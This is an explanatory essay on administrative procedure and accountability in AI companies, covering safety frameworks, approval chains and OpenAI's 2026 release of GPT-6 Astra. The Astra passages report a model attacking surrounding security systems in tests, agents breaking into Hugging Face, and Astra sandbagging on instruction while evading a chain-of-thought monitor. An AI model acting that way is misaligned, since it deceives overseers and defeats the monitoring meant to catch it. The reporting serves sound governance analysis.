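# Administrative procedure and accountability in AI development organisations

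## What bureaucracy and accountability mean in an AI company

Administrative procedure is the set of rules, approvals, records and reviews through which an organisation makes decisions. Accountability is a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a person or body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Scholars developed both ideas mainly with governments in mind, but the ideas also apply to organisations that train AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before an AI developer releases a model, its staff test it, report the results to managers and wait for approval. The developer designs most of this process itself, and outsiders, including the many people affected by a model they never use, see only part of it.

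### Weber on bureaucracy

The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Bureaucracy* (1921), used the word for a type of organisation, though in everyday speech it is a complaint about forms and delay. Rules divide the organisation's work into fixed duties and give each office limited authority to issue commands. The offices form a hierarchy, with higher ones supervising lower ones. Officials work from written documents, the "files", and keep them. They are trained for the job, do it full time and follow general rules that a newcomer can learn. The money and papers belong to the office, not the official, so a successor can take over when an official leaves.

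Weber thought this type of organisation had spread because it worked better than the alternatives. In *Economy and Society* (1968 English edition), which contains the text, he compared its advantage over other forms to that of machines over production by hand, because it was faster, more precise and often cheaper. He argued that a committee of equals is slower and its decisions less clear because its members have to compromise between rival views, and that dignitaries who govern in their spare time are slower still. Bureaucracy was also predictable because it followed what Weber called "calculable rules". If officials apply the same rule to everyone, outsiders can work out beforehand how a case will end. He conceded in passing that the same machinery makes it harder to treat each case on its merits. This matters for AI developers because a list of tests that staff wrote for last year's model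 may miss what is new in this year's.

Weber applied his account of bureaucracy to companies as well as the state. He held that it makes no difference to the character of a bureaucracy whether its authority is "private" or "public", and he called very large capitalist companies "unequalled models of strict bureaucratic organization". An AI developer with thousands of staff, a written release policy, named approvers and an archive of test results has most of the features he described, while a start-up whose founders settle everything in a chat channel has few. His account fits AI companies poorly on appeals. In it, the hierarchy gives "the governed" a regulated way to appeal from a lower office to a higher one. A company may offer its own staff such a route, but outsiders harmed by its model often have none.

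### Bovens's model of accountability

Weber's features describe how an organisation runs, but not whether it has to answer to anyone. The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens took up that question for the European Union, whose critics said its institutions answered to too few people. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he complained that "accountability" had become a dustbin for good intentions, and gave it a narrower definition that an observer can check. An actor is accountable when it has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

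Suppose an executive has approved the release of a new model and the board of directors wants an explanation. The executive is the actor and the board is the forum. The account is a memo that gives the test results, the known problems, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing now. Questioning starts when a director asks why the tests for misuse in hacking took four days instead of the planned two weeks. The board then reaches a judgement about whether the shortcut was reasonable or reckless. It may then impose consequences, such as withdrawing the model, cutting the executive's bonus or dismissing the executive.

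If an advisory council took the board's place, it would get the same memo and ask the same question, but it couldn't dismiss anyone or block anything, and its members would have signed confidentiality agreements. The executive could answer fully, say little or change the subject, and the model would stay on sale in every case. The council might still do some good, since a sharp question sometimes changes a mind, but it couldn't make an unwilling executive answer.

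Scholars disagree about whether that still counts as accountability. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that being held to account differs from merely supplying information because it carries the possibility of consequences, even if they never arrive. Kun (2025) applies the model to AI in *Can AI be Accountable?* and writes more bluntly that "if there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Bovens defines consequences broadly enough to include bad publicity and vetoes. The forum need not even act itself, since an ombudsman can expose a failure and leave parliament to apply the pressure. An advisory council that was free to publish its findings would therefore have some leverage, because publication could bring bad publicity or prompt others to act.

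The narrow definition also excludes transparency and consultation, which companies like to present as accountability. Many developers release a system card with a model, a document that reports its tests, known problems and safeguards. The card gives a forum information it can use, but publishing it doesn't oblige anyone to answer questions. Consultation is excluded because it takes place before a decision, while accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what the actor has already done.

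The choice of forum matters as much as its powers. Bovens distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, and notes that they apply different standards to the same conduct. A board might ask whether a release served the company, while a court might ask whether it broke the law. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues combine Bovens's model with moral philosophy and argue that people harmed by someone's faulty action almost always belong in the forum, in person or through representatives. By that test, a board without those people or their representatives is an incomplete forum, however tough its questions.

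### The problem of many hands

The example was also slightly simplified, because it had a single executive to question, whereas dozens of people shape a real release. One person chooses the training data, another decides what score counts as a pass, and a third sets the date. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) used the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of holding any one official morally responsible for a decision to which many contributed in different ways. The usual remedies are to blame whoever is at the top or the whole group, but Thompson thought both distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask whether each person's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

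In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) examines common excuses people give to avoid responsibility. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because everyone in the organisation could say it, and then nobody would be responsible. An AI developer makes the same excuse for a whole company when it points to a rival about to release something similar. The rival may be real, and its release may affect how much harm the developer's own release adds, but on Thompson's reasoning this doesn't remove the developer's responsibility. Ignorance fails as an excuse when an executive should have expected mistakes of that kind, for instance because staff had strong incentives to finish fast.

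Even so, Thompson admits that everyone's shares of the blame, added together, can still seem small compared with the damage. He proposes making named people responsible for the organisation's design. They would watch for structural faults, recommend or make repairs, and be held accountable if they failed to do so. They would need to be both independent and well informed, and he concedes that these requirements are in tension, since inside knowledge tends to come from friendly insiders.

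The problem gets worse over time, because staff often leave before anyone can see that the rules they wrote work badly. Bovens describes the conduct of organisations as an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can avoid having to work out who did what by treating the organisation itself as the actor, and courts and regulators often do so for this reason. But the individuals inside the organisation may then never have to explain themselves.

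The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who co-wrote the 2022 paper with Cooper, had applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, listing it as one of four barriers to accountability. The others were treating bugs as nobody's fault, blaming the computer, and licence terms that let a company own software while disclaiming liability for it. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning raises all four barriers. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility is lost once an AI system joins the work of an office. They are writing about public bodies, and they insist that such sinks come from people's design decisions rather than the technology itself, a view close to Thompson's.

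### Procedure, outcome and the gap between paper and work

A forum also has to decide what the actor answers for. Procedural accountability concerns whether the actor took the required steps, while outcome accountability concerns whether the result was good. If a team ran every test in the policy but its model later helped a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the team did well on procedure and poorly on outcome. The reverse is true of a team that skipped half the tests and whose model, by luck, caused no harm.

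Experimental psychologists have found considerable benefits in holding people accountable for their process. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, reviews that research and points out gaps in it. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three experiments in which people made judgements from several cues. Those accountable for their process judged better than those accountable for results on relatively simple tasks, but not on more complex tasks, in which the cues matter in combination. Deciding whether a model is safe to release seems closer to the complex tasks, though laboratory exercises differ greatly from release meetings.

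AI developers still have a practical reason to rely on procedure. The outcomes that worry people most are rare or have not happened yet, and no forum wants to wait for them before judging a developer. It therefore matters whether staff follow the written procedure, and there is an old argument that they often won't.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguish an organisation's daily work from its formal structure, which is its chart of departments and posts and the goals and policies that tie them together. Weber's successors assumed that organisations adopt such structures because they coordinate work well. Meyer and Rowan add that society comes to expect certain offices and programmes of any respectable organisation, so having them brings legitimacy and money, whether or not they do much. But the expected structure often fits the work badly. Organisations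 cope by separating the two, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Goals become vague, inspection becomes ceremonial, and managers avoid data on results. Meyer and Rowan give the example that "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Under decoupling, people assume that everyone else is acting in good faith.

Meyer and Rowan expect less decoupling where outsiders can easily judge the product and more where they can't, as in research and development units. An AI developer seems to fit both descriptions. Customers quickly notice if a model writes bad code, but almost nobody outside the company can tell whether a risk assessment was any good. If the theory holds, written policy and actual practice should diverge most easily on the safety side of the company. This is only a prediction, and Meyer and Rowan drew their illustrations largely from schools and hospitals. They also thought that committed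 staff in decoupled organisations work hard, informally, to get good results. Later scholars, above all the sociologist Lauren Edelman, studied a legal version of the pattern called symbolic compliance, in which a company adopts offices and policies that look like obedience to a law without changing what it does.

### A yardstick from administrative law

Administrative law governs how public agencies make decisions. Its details differ between countries and between kinds of decision, but five demands recur.

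- Notice: the agency tells people what it intends to do while they can still respond.
- A hearing: those people can put their side, in person or in writing, before the agency decides.
- Reasons: the agency explains the decision and deals with the serious objections.
- A record: it keeps the evidence behind the decision, so that others can check the reasons against it.
- Review: somebody who did not make the decision can overturn it.

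In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), for example, the US Supreme Court held that New York had to give people a hearing before it cut off their welfare benefits. The Court required proper notice, a decision based on the evidence at the hearing, a statement of reasons and an impartial person to decide.

Most of these duties do not bind private companies. The federal Administrative Procedure Act covers US government agencies, and the constitutional right to due process restrains the state. But American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain why they took down a user's post. Newer AI laws require some developers to report certain things, which is a much weaker duty than holding a hearing. In general, an AI developer can decide in private to release a model, without hearing anyone who objects.

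There is a case for not requiring AI companies to hear objections to their decisions. A government agency can compel people, whereas a company's customers can go elsewhere, and hearing every objection would sacrifice the speed that Weber admired in bureaucracy. The argument is weaker for affected groups, the people who bear the consequences of a decision whether or not they use the product. For example, someone whose voice a fraudster has cloned can't escape the harm by switching to another company.

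### Who does what in an AI developer

Job titles, reporting lines and the power to approve or stop a model vary between companies, but the broad division of labour is similar. Researchers design and train the models. Product teams turn them into services for sale and face the most direct pressure from launch dates and competitors. Safety staff test models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, build safeguards, and write much of the material that others use to make decisions. They form a separate department in some companies and work inside the research teams in others. Executives set budgets and priorities and settle disputes between the other groups. The board of directors appoints and can remove the chief executive, and it oversees the company on behalf of its owners or, in some cases, to serve a stated public mission.

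In Bovens's terms, most of these people are both actors and forums. A research manager, for example, questions the team below and answers to the executive above. Thompson's tension between independence and knowledge is present throughout. Safety staff know the models well, but they may have to criticise the plans of executives who control their budgets and careers. Outside directors depend less on those executives for their income, but they meet only occasionally and get most of their information about a model from the executives they are supposed to question.

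## Written safety policies and how companies change them

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it does when a model reaches specified capability levels. Companies began to publish them voluntarily in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, counted twelve that had published one.

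The core of a framework is a conditional rule that specifies a dangerous capability a model might develop (the capability threshold), the evidence that would show a model has it, and what the developer must then do, such as add safeguards or stop training. The appeal of such a rule is that the company decides how to respond before a finished model and a launch date make caution harder.

### One threshold from definition to release

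OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, which generally calls for safeguards before release, and a Critical threshold, which also calls for safeguards during development. In 2026, OpenAI decided that a model called Astra had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

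A model can meet that threshold in two ways. It can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. Someone has to judge how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened".

The first evidence comes from automated tests. Staff choose in advance the score that would suggest a model has reached the threshold. The results go in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper testing, such as attacks on the model by human experts. The framework calls for "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so a score alone doesn't determine the decision.

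OpenAI took about four weeks to determine whether Astra had Critical cyber capability. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule it out. Staff then ran more tests, described on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks from known flaws, but the staff worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. They built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. During that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. The rule requires "many" systems and these examples cover rather few,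 so the company seems to have used its judgement cautiously.

The strictest part of OpenAI's policy requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI didn't stop all work on Astra. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on models meant for release. In August it stopped uses of Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Smaller-scale training and testing continued.

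Whether this complied with the rule depends on how one reads the rule. OpenAI could argue that the new security rules were the Critical standard, so work that met them could continue, or that the halt didn't apply before the formal finding of 1 September. A stricter reader would answer that the company was writing the standard when it already had the model.

Before release, somebody must also decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework gives no numerical threshold for this, and it doesn't include the target that staff set for each safeguard. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test with planted temptations, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

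These are large improvements, but a reader of the framework can't tell whether 91.5% is enough. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review of the 2025 text, found it clearly better than its predecessor but complained that it generally specifies no level of assurance for safeguards, and so "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI released the model on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

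### How Anthropic's pledge to pause changed

OpenAI interpreted its rule leniently without changing the text, whereas Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It defined ascending AI Safety Levels, each with required controls.

A year later, the company reviewed its compliance with the policy and found four shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late. Staff had changed a test of autonomy without amending the policy, although the policy arguably required an amendment. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and one set wasn't designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged the danger minimal, which is plausible for the three-day delay. But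 in three of the four cases, it responded partly by changing the policy. Version 2.0, in October 2024, allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three and replaced the fixed margin with more general wording.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy kept the pledge not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but the next two versions weakened smaller commitments. Version 2.1, in March 2025, dropped a promise to have the tests for the next safety level ready in advance, though it also added new thresholds. Version 2.2, in May 2025, no longer required security at the third safety level to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders.

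By early 2026 the thresholds had become hard to apply. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its safety policy, a complete rewrite.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 on 8 July, has a table that separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, the industry column calls for a strong argument that even users backed by a powerful state could not do catastrophic harm by using or stealing the model. The company column lists security research projects, logs of all critical development work, systematic alignment tests and published Risk Reports,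 periodic assessments of the overall risk from its models. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic sets out its more detailed goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes them as public goals, not hard commitments, and promises to grade its progress openly and to try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it. In April it reported that it had met two of the goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention.

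Amendments since the rewrite have strengthened oversight in some ways and weakened it in others. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from the board, to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Version 3.4 required the company to disclose every redaction in a published report. It also narrowed the group of staff guaranteed to see an unredacted report, from everybody with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

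### What rivals have to do with it

Anthropic justifies the rewrite as a response to a collective-action problem, arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without any, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

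This argument has some merit, because a pause by one company does little for the public if its customers move to a worse one. But critics can answer that this is the "someone else would have" excuse, which Thompson rejected, and that each developer that uses it gives the others a reason to go on. The argument also assumes that rivals' behaviour is fixed, although Anthropic hopes to influence them by example, and a costly pause would be about as strong an example as a company could set.

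Anthropic retained two promises to delay, both limited to models that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

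This does not cover the situation that the collective-action argument describes, a close race with at least one careless rival. In that situation, Anthropic commits only to "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, and without clear evidence neither promise clearly applies. As a procedural check, both the board and the trust must still approve the Risk Report when marginal risk (the risk Anthropic's models add to what rivals' models already pose) plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

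Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy has allowed it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system in the same area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to show that they are stronger. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had released a similar one, although it had earlier promised to release nothing above "medium risk".

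The duty to announce is the best thing about the clause, because it gives outsiders a decision to object to. The promise to stay ahead of the rival offers little protection if the rival is reckless, so the clause depends mostly on the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework requires no separate announcement when it does.

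### Who may change the text

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the safety policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them in consultation with the trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend changes to the Preparedness Framework to the company's leadership. OpenAI published version 2 of the framework with a change log. The company deals with many of its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and treats the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks.

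By the standards of administrative law, both companies do fairly well at giving reasons and keeping records, but badly at giving notice and holding hearings. Anthropic could apply a change the same day it publishes it, and nobody outside the company has a right to comment first. Comments still sometimes have an effect. Version 3.1, for example, clarified two passages that readers had queried.

In version 2, OpenAI said it expected, but did not promise, to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the first warning about Astra, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework to combine safeguards for training and release. Press reports put it more strongly. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described a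 rewrite already in progress, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the old text, most of it from 2023, no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by mid-November. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was still "working on a framework" to codify this. OpenAI's news page, *Safety*, lists no new Preparedness Framework between 7 October and 9 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, keeps the categories and levels of version 2. The release post for the same models, which ptd (2026) quotes in *Pham_Truong_Dat's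 Shortform*, still links to the April 2025 announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI has therefore released at least three models at the Critical level, GPT-6 Astra and two GPT-6.2 models, under a framework that it had expected to update before releasing the first.

### How the frameworks score

Anthropic and OpenAI are not unusual in leaving so much open. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on how other safety-critical industries manage risk. The criteria fall into four groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. The scores, published in December 2025, ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices already found among the twelve would score 52%, so a good part of the shortfall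 doesn't come from unsolved science.

Nearly all the companies shared the worst gaps. They generally did not set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or look systematically for risks nobody had yet identified. Without a numerical limit, readers have the same problem as they do with Astra's refusal rate. Two months after the study, Anthropic moved further from a clear commitment to pause by making its pledge depend on what rivals do.

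Readers shouldn't rely too much on the percentages, which depend on the choice of criteria and measure what companies wrote. A developer could be far more or less careful in practice than its score suggests.

### Whether a rule its author can rewrite constrains anything

A sceptic could point out that Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause as the thresholds came near, and that OpenAI worked out its Critical safeguards when it already had a model that might need them. Neither policy required the consent of anyone outside the company. On this view, a promise that a company can withdraw as soon as it becomes difficult to keep is hard to tell apart from a description of the company's current plans.

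Yet self-imposed rules have constrained the companies. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its security work in August. It also treated its tests as more than a formality when it called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

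It is less clear how much the written framework influenced these decisions, since managers might have made the same ones without it. The security work followed a break-in. Honesty isn't one of the framework's three tracked categories, though OpenAI does count low rates of deception as possible evidence that a model is safe.

Companies' written safety policies are weak because they give no outsider the power to hold a company to the old text until it has properly adopted a new one. The power to amend is not itself the weakness, since public agencies can also rewrite their rules and few people consider those rules empty. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the US Supreme Court held that the attorney general had to follow his own regulations while they were in force. An American agency that wants a different rule usually has to publish a proposal, take comments and explain the change, and a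 court can check that it did.

Companies can reply that a rule frozen in 2023 would be useless by now, and they are right about tests. Once Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, the benchmark could not measure any further improvement. Anthropic's old safety margin relied on predictions that its staff didn't know how to make. Its threshold for automating AI research has been even harder to define. One way to cross it is for AI to help double the rate of progress in the field. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of its policy that this meant progress in what AI systems can do, not the productivity of researchers. In version 3.4, it added that a model doesn't cross the threshold if its help only offsets a slowdown from other causes. If Anthropic couldn't amend the policy, it would be stuck with a definition that its own staff found unclear.

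Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause mainly because of competitors, not because the pledge had become outdated as a benchmark does. It had already loosened its tests in version 2.0 of its policy while keeping the pledge. OpenAI has likewise kept the same definition of Critical cybersecurity capability since April 2025, although the tests behind it changed within weeks.

A framework could let staff revise tests freely but make the pledge much harder to alter, such as by requiring six months' notice or an independent body's consent. Anthropic's duty to consult the trust is a weaker protection because the trust can't veto an amendment. Even a pledge with stronger protection would leave the company exposed to careless rivals. Anthropic thinks the best remedy is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

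## Who can approve or stop a model

People have to make the hardest judgements under a safety framework. They decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, whether the safeguards are good enough, and whether the company can accept the risk that remains once those safeguards are in place (the residual risk). Companies organise these decisions as a chain of approval, in which a report moves from the staff who tested the model to a committee or an executive, and sometimes on to the board.

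The people in the approval chain hold different powers. An adviser gives an opinion that the decision-maker can ignore. Someone with the power to delay can hold up a release until staff run another test or answer a question. A veto stops the release unless someone more senior overrules it. The power to dismiss staff affects all the other powers, because an officer will hesitate to veto the plans of an executive who can replace them.

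### OpenAI's chain

OpenAI's staff write two reports under the Preparedness Framework. The Capabilities Report gives the results of the automated tests. The Safeguards Report lists the ways a model could cause severe harm, matches each with safeguards, gives evidence of how well they work, and assesses the remaining risk. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group. After reading the Safeguards Report, the group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others.

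The group can only advise. Under the framework, "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept residual risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and picks the chair, who has the last word within the group. The framework says leadership can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster", so members who keep asking for tests can delay a release only for as long as the chief executive allows.

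Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under the framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, but only the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The committee seems to have gained a stronger power outside the framework, as *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, a news summary, reports that it can delay or halt releases it considers unsafe. This power was a condition of the agreements with California and Delaware that allowed OpenAI to adopt a new business structure.

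Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation* adds that the committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation, not to the company that sells the models. Its fact-check confirmed the committee's authority over safety practices but found no explicit mention of halting releases in the text it checked. Most likely, the committee can block a release, but only the full board can reverse any other decision, such as one to continue a training run.

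### Anthropic's chain

At Anthropic, subject experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Other staff then check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

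Sending the comments with the report is a good rule, because the people at the top see the objections in the critics' own words. The double approval may matter more. Anthropic doesn't say what happens if the two executives disagree, but if both must approve, the officer has a veto that nobody below the chief executive has at OpenAI. The strength of that veto depends on who can remove the officer. The policy describes the officer as "a designated member of staff" and doesn't specify who appoints them.

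The officer also interprets the policy, checks major contracts against it, oversees the resources for carrying it out and receives reports of possible breaches. This concentrates knowledge in one person, who often has to judge the results of their own earlier decisions. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one board member must receive it.

A Risk Report comes out every three to six months, not with each model. Between reports, the officer approves individual decisions, and the company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. If the company starts using a powerful model internally between reports, the next report must discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable. The board and the Trust may therefore learn of a decision after it has taken effect.

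If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision, however, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve it. The two executives who would lose sole control of the decision are the first to judge whether that role was "major". The board and the Trust could challenge their judgement, since they receive the report either way, but ordinarily they receive it only after the executives have approved it.

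### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust's main power is to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, do this through a special class of shares. Under the plan Anthropic announced in 2023, the share of board seats they fill was to grow over time to a majority. They can influence a release indirectly, since they choose directors, the directors choose the chief executive, and the chief executive approves models. This could change the company's direction over several years, but it is far too slow to stop a model that is about to be released.

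The safety policy gives the Trust some faster tools. The Trust can request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approves the choice of reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. It cannot veto an ordinary release.

Critics dispute how independent the Trust is. The 2023 announcement also said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch argued in 2024 that this might make the Trust powerless, because Anthropic had not published how large the majority had to be. Anthropic had called the provision a failsafe for an experimental arrangement and said that the required majority would rise as the Trust's powers grew. A failsafe is reasonable when nobody has tried an arrangement before and nobody elects the trustees, but shareholders would have the strongest reason to use it when safety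 and profit conflict.

Even an undisputed power to dismiss can fail in practice. OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. Directors chosen by the Trust could face the same pressure.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind's written rules give its committees more authority than OpenAI's do. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council approve the plan for dealing with a dangerous capability. General release is allowed only after the appropriate body accepts the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough. The framework lists several possible bodies, all inside Google, but doesn't specify which one decides in a given case.

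The 2025 risk management framework of Elon Musk's xAI provides for "risk owners", people responsible for reducing particular risks, but sets out no comparable sequence of committee, executive and board.

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Safety Advisory Group | Subject experts and staff who comment | Safety staff | Risk owners |
| Delay | Chief executive or delegate; board safety committee, for releases | Chief executive; Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal councils | Not specified |
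| Veto | Chief executive or delegate; board safety committee, for releases; full board | Chief executive; Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust where marginal risk plays a major role | Internal councils | Not specified |
| Dismiss | Leadership picks the advisory group; the board can remove the chief executive | The board can remove the chief executive; the Trust can remove some directors | Google's management | The company's management |

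### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

Outsiders can follow most of the steps in OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, which is rare. The company reached its first finding, that Astra might be Critical, on the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests and some expert assessments. By the next day it was pausing some internal work on the model and had put monitors on every use of it as an agent, to alert the security team to suspicious behaviour. OpenAI announced all this under the company's name and did not identify the people who had reached the conclusion.

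The evidence from the next few weeks was mixed. In one test, experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser without hints. It succeeded after 29 hours, but against a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. The security firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

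The Critical threshold depends on what a model can do to hardened systems, so someone had to weigh the in-house results against Irregular's, and chose the stricter classification. In a post on 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It also described a new round of attacks on those safeguards as still under way.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on release day, 3 September, gives the clearest statement of who decided. It says that the internal Safeguards Report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the determination by "OpenAI leadership" that the safeguards were sufficient. This matches the decision chain in the framework, but "leadership" can mean the chief executive or a delegate, so a reader can't tell whether Altman made the decision.

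OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September don't name a decision-maker, mention the board's safety committee or say whether anyone in the approval chain argued against release. The committee may well have examined the release, since it can do so without publishing anything.

OpenAI's leadership accepted some substantial residual risks with Astra. The model is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the working notes that monitors read. Testers told it to do badly on purpose on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of them for Sol. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried this covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Astra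 before release, had limited time and could not complete its tests of whether monitors could keep track of the model when it worked as an agent.

There was also good evidence for releasing Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. An executive could reasonably decide to release a model that misbehaves less, even if its misbehaviour would be harder to catch. The public can read the evidence on both sides but not the reasoning of whoever made the decision.

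OpenAI also limited the release it approved. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in an access programme, with paying users and developers to follow "in the coming days". Only a small group of testers had access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Releasing in stages lets the company delay or stop after approval, before most people have access, but a gap of a few days leaves little time to learn anything.

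### The dispute over the Preparedness team

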